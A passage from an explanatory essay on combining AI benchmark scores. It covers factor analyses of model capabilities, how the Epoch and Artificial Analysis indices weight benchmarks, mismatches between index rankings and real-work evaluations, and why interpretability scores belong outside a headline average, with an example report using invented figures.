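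The claim about retrieval has weaker support. STEM is a poor proxy for reasoning, since college biology requires a lot of recall, while formal logic, which MMLU's designers put outside STEM, requires very little. Paquin and Jain also scored each question on nine features of its text, such as the number of reasoning steps it seems to need. Together, the features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Only one, the density of names, affected difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM subjects after the strictest correction. The audit supports reporting separate STEM and non-STEM scores for people who need them, but it doesn't establish that MMLU mainly tests retrieval.

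The 0.965 correlation also doesn't show that one score is enough, because the 1,000 models range from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion, and such a wide range raises any correlation. A company's shortlist might contain only models of similar strength. If the standard deviation of general ability were a quarter as large on that shortlist, and the differences specific to STEM and non-STEM stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.63. Some models also have unusually large gaps between the two abilities. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability, while the gap was under 0.25 for 83.5% of models.

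### Separating size from capability

If larger models do better at everything, a general factor may just measure size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and models' scores on it rose with their number of parameters ($R^2$ = 0.474). Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores, allowing for error at each step. The largest factors then explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

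Another result in the thesis undermines this explanation. The new model also transforms the scores, to allow for guessing and for the way accuracy levels off near 100%. When Kearns applied the transformation without including size, the factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The transformation therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. But a similar transformation raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data to 91.8%, so these shares depend heavily on the data and the method.

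The structured model predicted hidden subtasks better than principal components, with an average error of 1.156 against 1.473, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask. A simpler analysis is more informative. After Kearns removed each subtask's trend with model size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains.

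Researchers who want to know whether two benchmarks measure different things should make adjustments like these for size or release date. Most buyers shouldn't use the adjusted scores. The homework company needs a model that corrects sums properly, even if the model does so because it is large.

### How two public indices combine benchmarks

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and version 5 gives its four categories equal weight. Readers can see the weights and recalculate the index with their own, as long as Artificial Analysis publishes the separate scores.

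The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, which, as Zhu notes, placed 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. The method is like item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model can have a score without being tested on every benchmark. Nobody sets the weights directly. A benchmark has the most influence on the scores of models whose ability is close to its difficulty, and very little on the scores of models that get nearly everything right. But the method assumes that a single ability determines performance on all the benchmarks.

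Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for separate domains, which can rank models differently from the overall index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. It scores 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for software engineering would have picked the weaker one.

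Small gaps on such an index also deserve caution because new results can change the scores of models that haven't changed when it estimates everything together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* newsletter of 23 October, put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above its score in Lee's breakdown and equal to Astra's score there. Anyone quoting a score should therefore give its date.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

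Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors. These two models led the Epoch Capabilities Index with roughly equal scores, but on the staff's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

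A gap like this is less surprising than it looks. In Zhu's data, predicting a model's score on an economic benchmark from its average on the other benchmarks gave an error of about 0.47 standard deviations. If these errors are independent across models, two models with the same average will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations on any one of those benchmarks (0.47 × √2). Real work probably differs from the benchmarks more than the benchmarks differ from one another. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind.

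The 17 points are not a precise estimate either, because the October test had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points in either direction. The tasks also all came from one research organisation.

A different model came first when the tasks came from other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The researchers deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, in effect giving them a weight of zero, so someone choosing a model for a local council would need other evidence.

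### Why interpretability scores should stay out of the average

An average is only useful if its parts describe the model and if a gain on one can reasonably make up for a loss on another. Interpretability scores meet neither condition, so they should be reported separately from the headline number. The argument for including them is that many readers look only at that number, and developers work on what raises their leaderboard scores.

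A circuit score measures how well one method explained one behaviour. Another method can reverse the order of two models, as happened with Gemma and Qwen on the colour questions. An evaluator might convert the earlier circuit–model distances for simple additions, 0.08 for model A and 0.15 for model B, to scores of 92 and 85 out of 100, then average them with the capability scores of 70 and 71. A would lead by 81 to 78. If a different method swapped the two distances, B would lead by 81.5 to 77.5. The overall ranking would therefore depend on the choice of method, even though the capability scores had not changed.

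Scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which gives their average some meaning, but scores on tests of explanations often don't. In some experiments, training a model to do better on one test of its written reasoning lowered its score on another, and some measures of sparse autoencoders gave better autoencoders worse scores. Outsiders also can't run tests that require access to a closed model's internals. Counting the missing scores as zero would treat the model as if it had failed those tests, and leaving them out would mean comparing averages of different tests.

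A company that cares about explanations can set a separate requirement, such as a limit on how often an explanation misleads people. This gives developers a reason to improve explanations without anyone deciding how many points of accuracy a good explanation is worth. The example below shows what the homework company's report could look like, using invented figures and 300 items per capability.

| Group | Measure | Model A | Model B | Difference or control |
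|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Factual recall | 80% | 70% | A by 10 ± 5.2 |
| Capability | Arithmetic reasoning | 60% | 75% | B by 15 ± 6.1 |
| Capability | Instruction following | 70% | 68% | A by 2 ± 5.3 |
| Capability | Average weighted for homework: arithmetic 50%, instructions 30%, recall 20% | 67.0% | 71.9% | B by 4.9 ± 3.6 |
| Explanations | Normalized gain in predicting the model's answers | 0.30 | 0.24 | With another model's explanations: 0.23 and 0.20 |
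| Explanations | Correct predictions that became wrong after reading the explanation | 6% | 9% | Limit set in advance: 10% |
| Internal analysis | Circuit–model distance, additions below 100 (0 is best) | 0.08 | 0.15 | Random circuits: 0.73 and 0.71 |

The weighted average covers only capabilities. For a closed model, the last row would read "not available". The company has to fix the weights before it sees the results. The homework weights favour B, but with equal weights B's lead would be 1 ± 3.2 points, too small to separate the models. If the company had also set a pass mark of 90% for arithmetic, it would have to reject both models, however it combined the scores.
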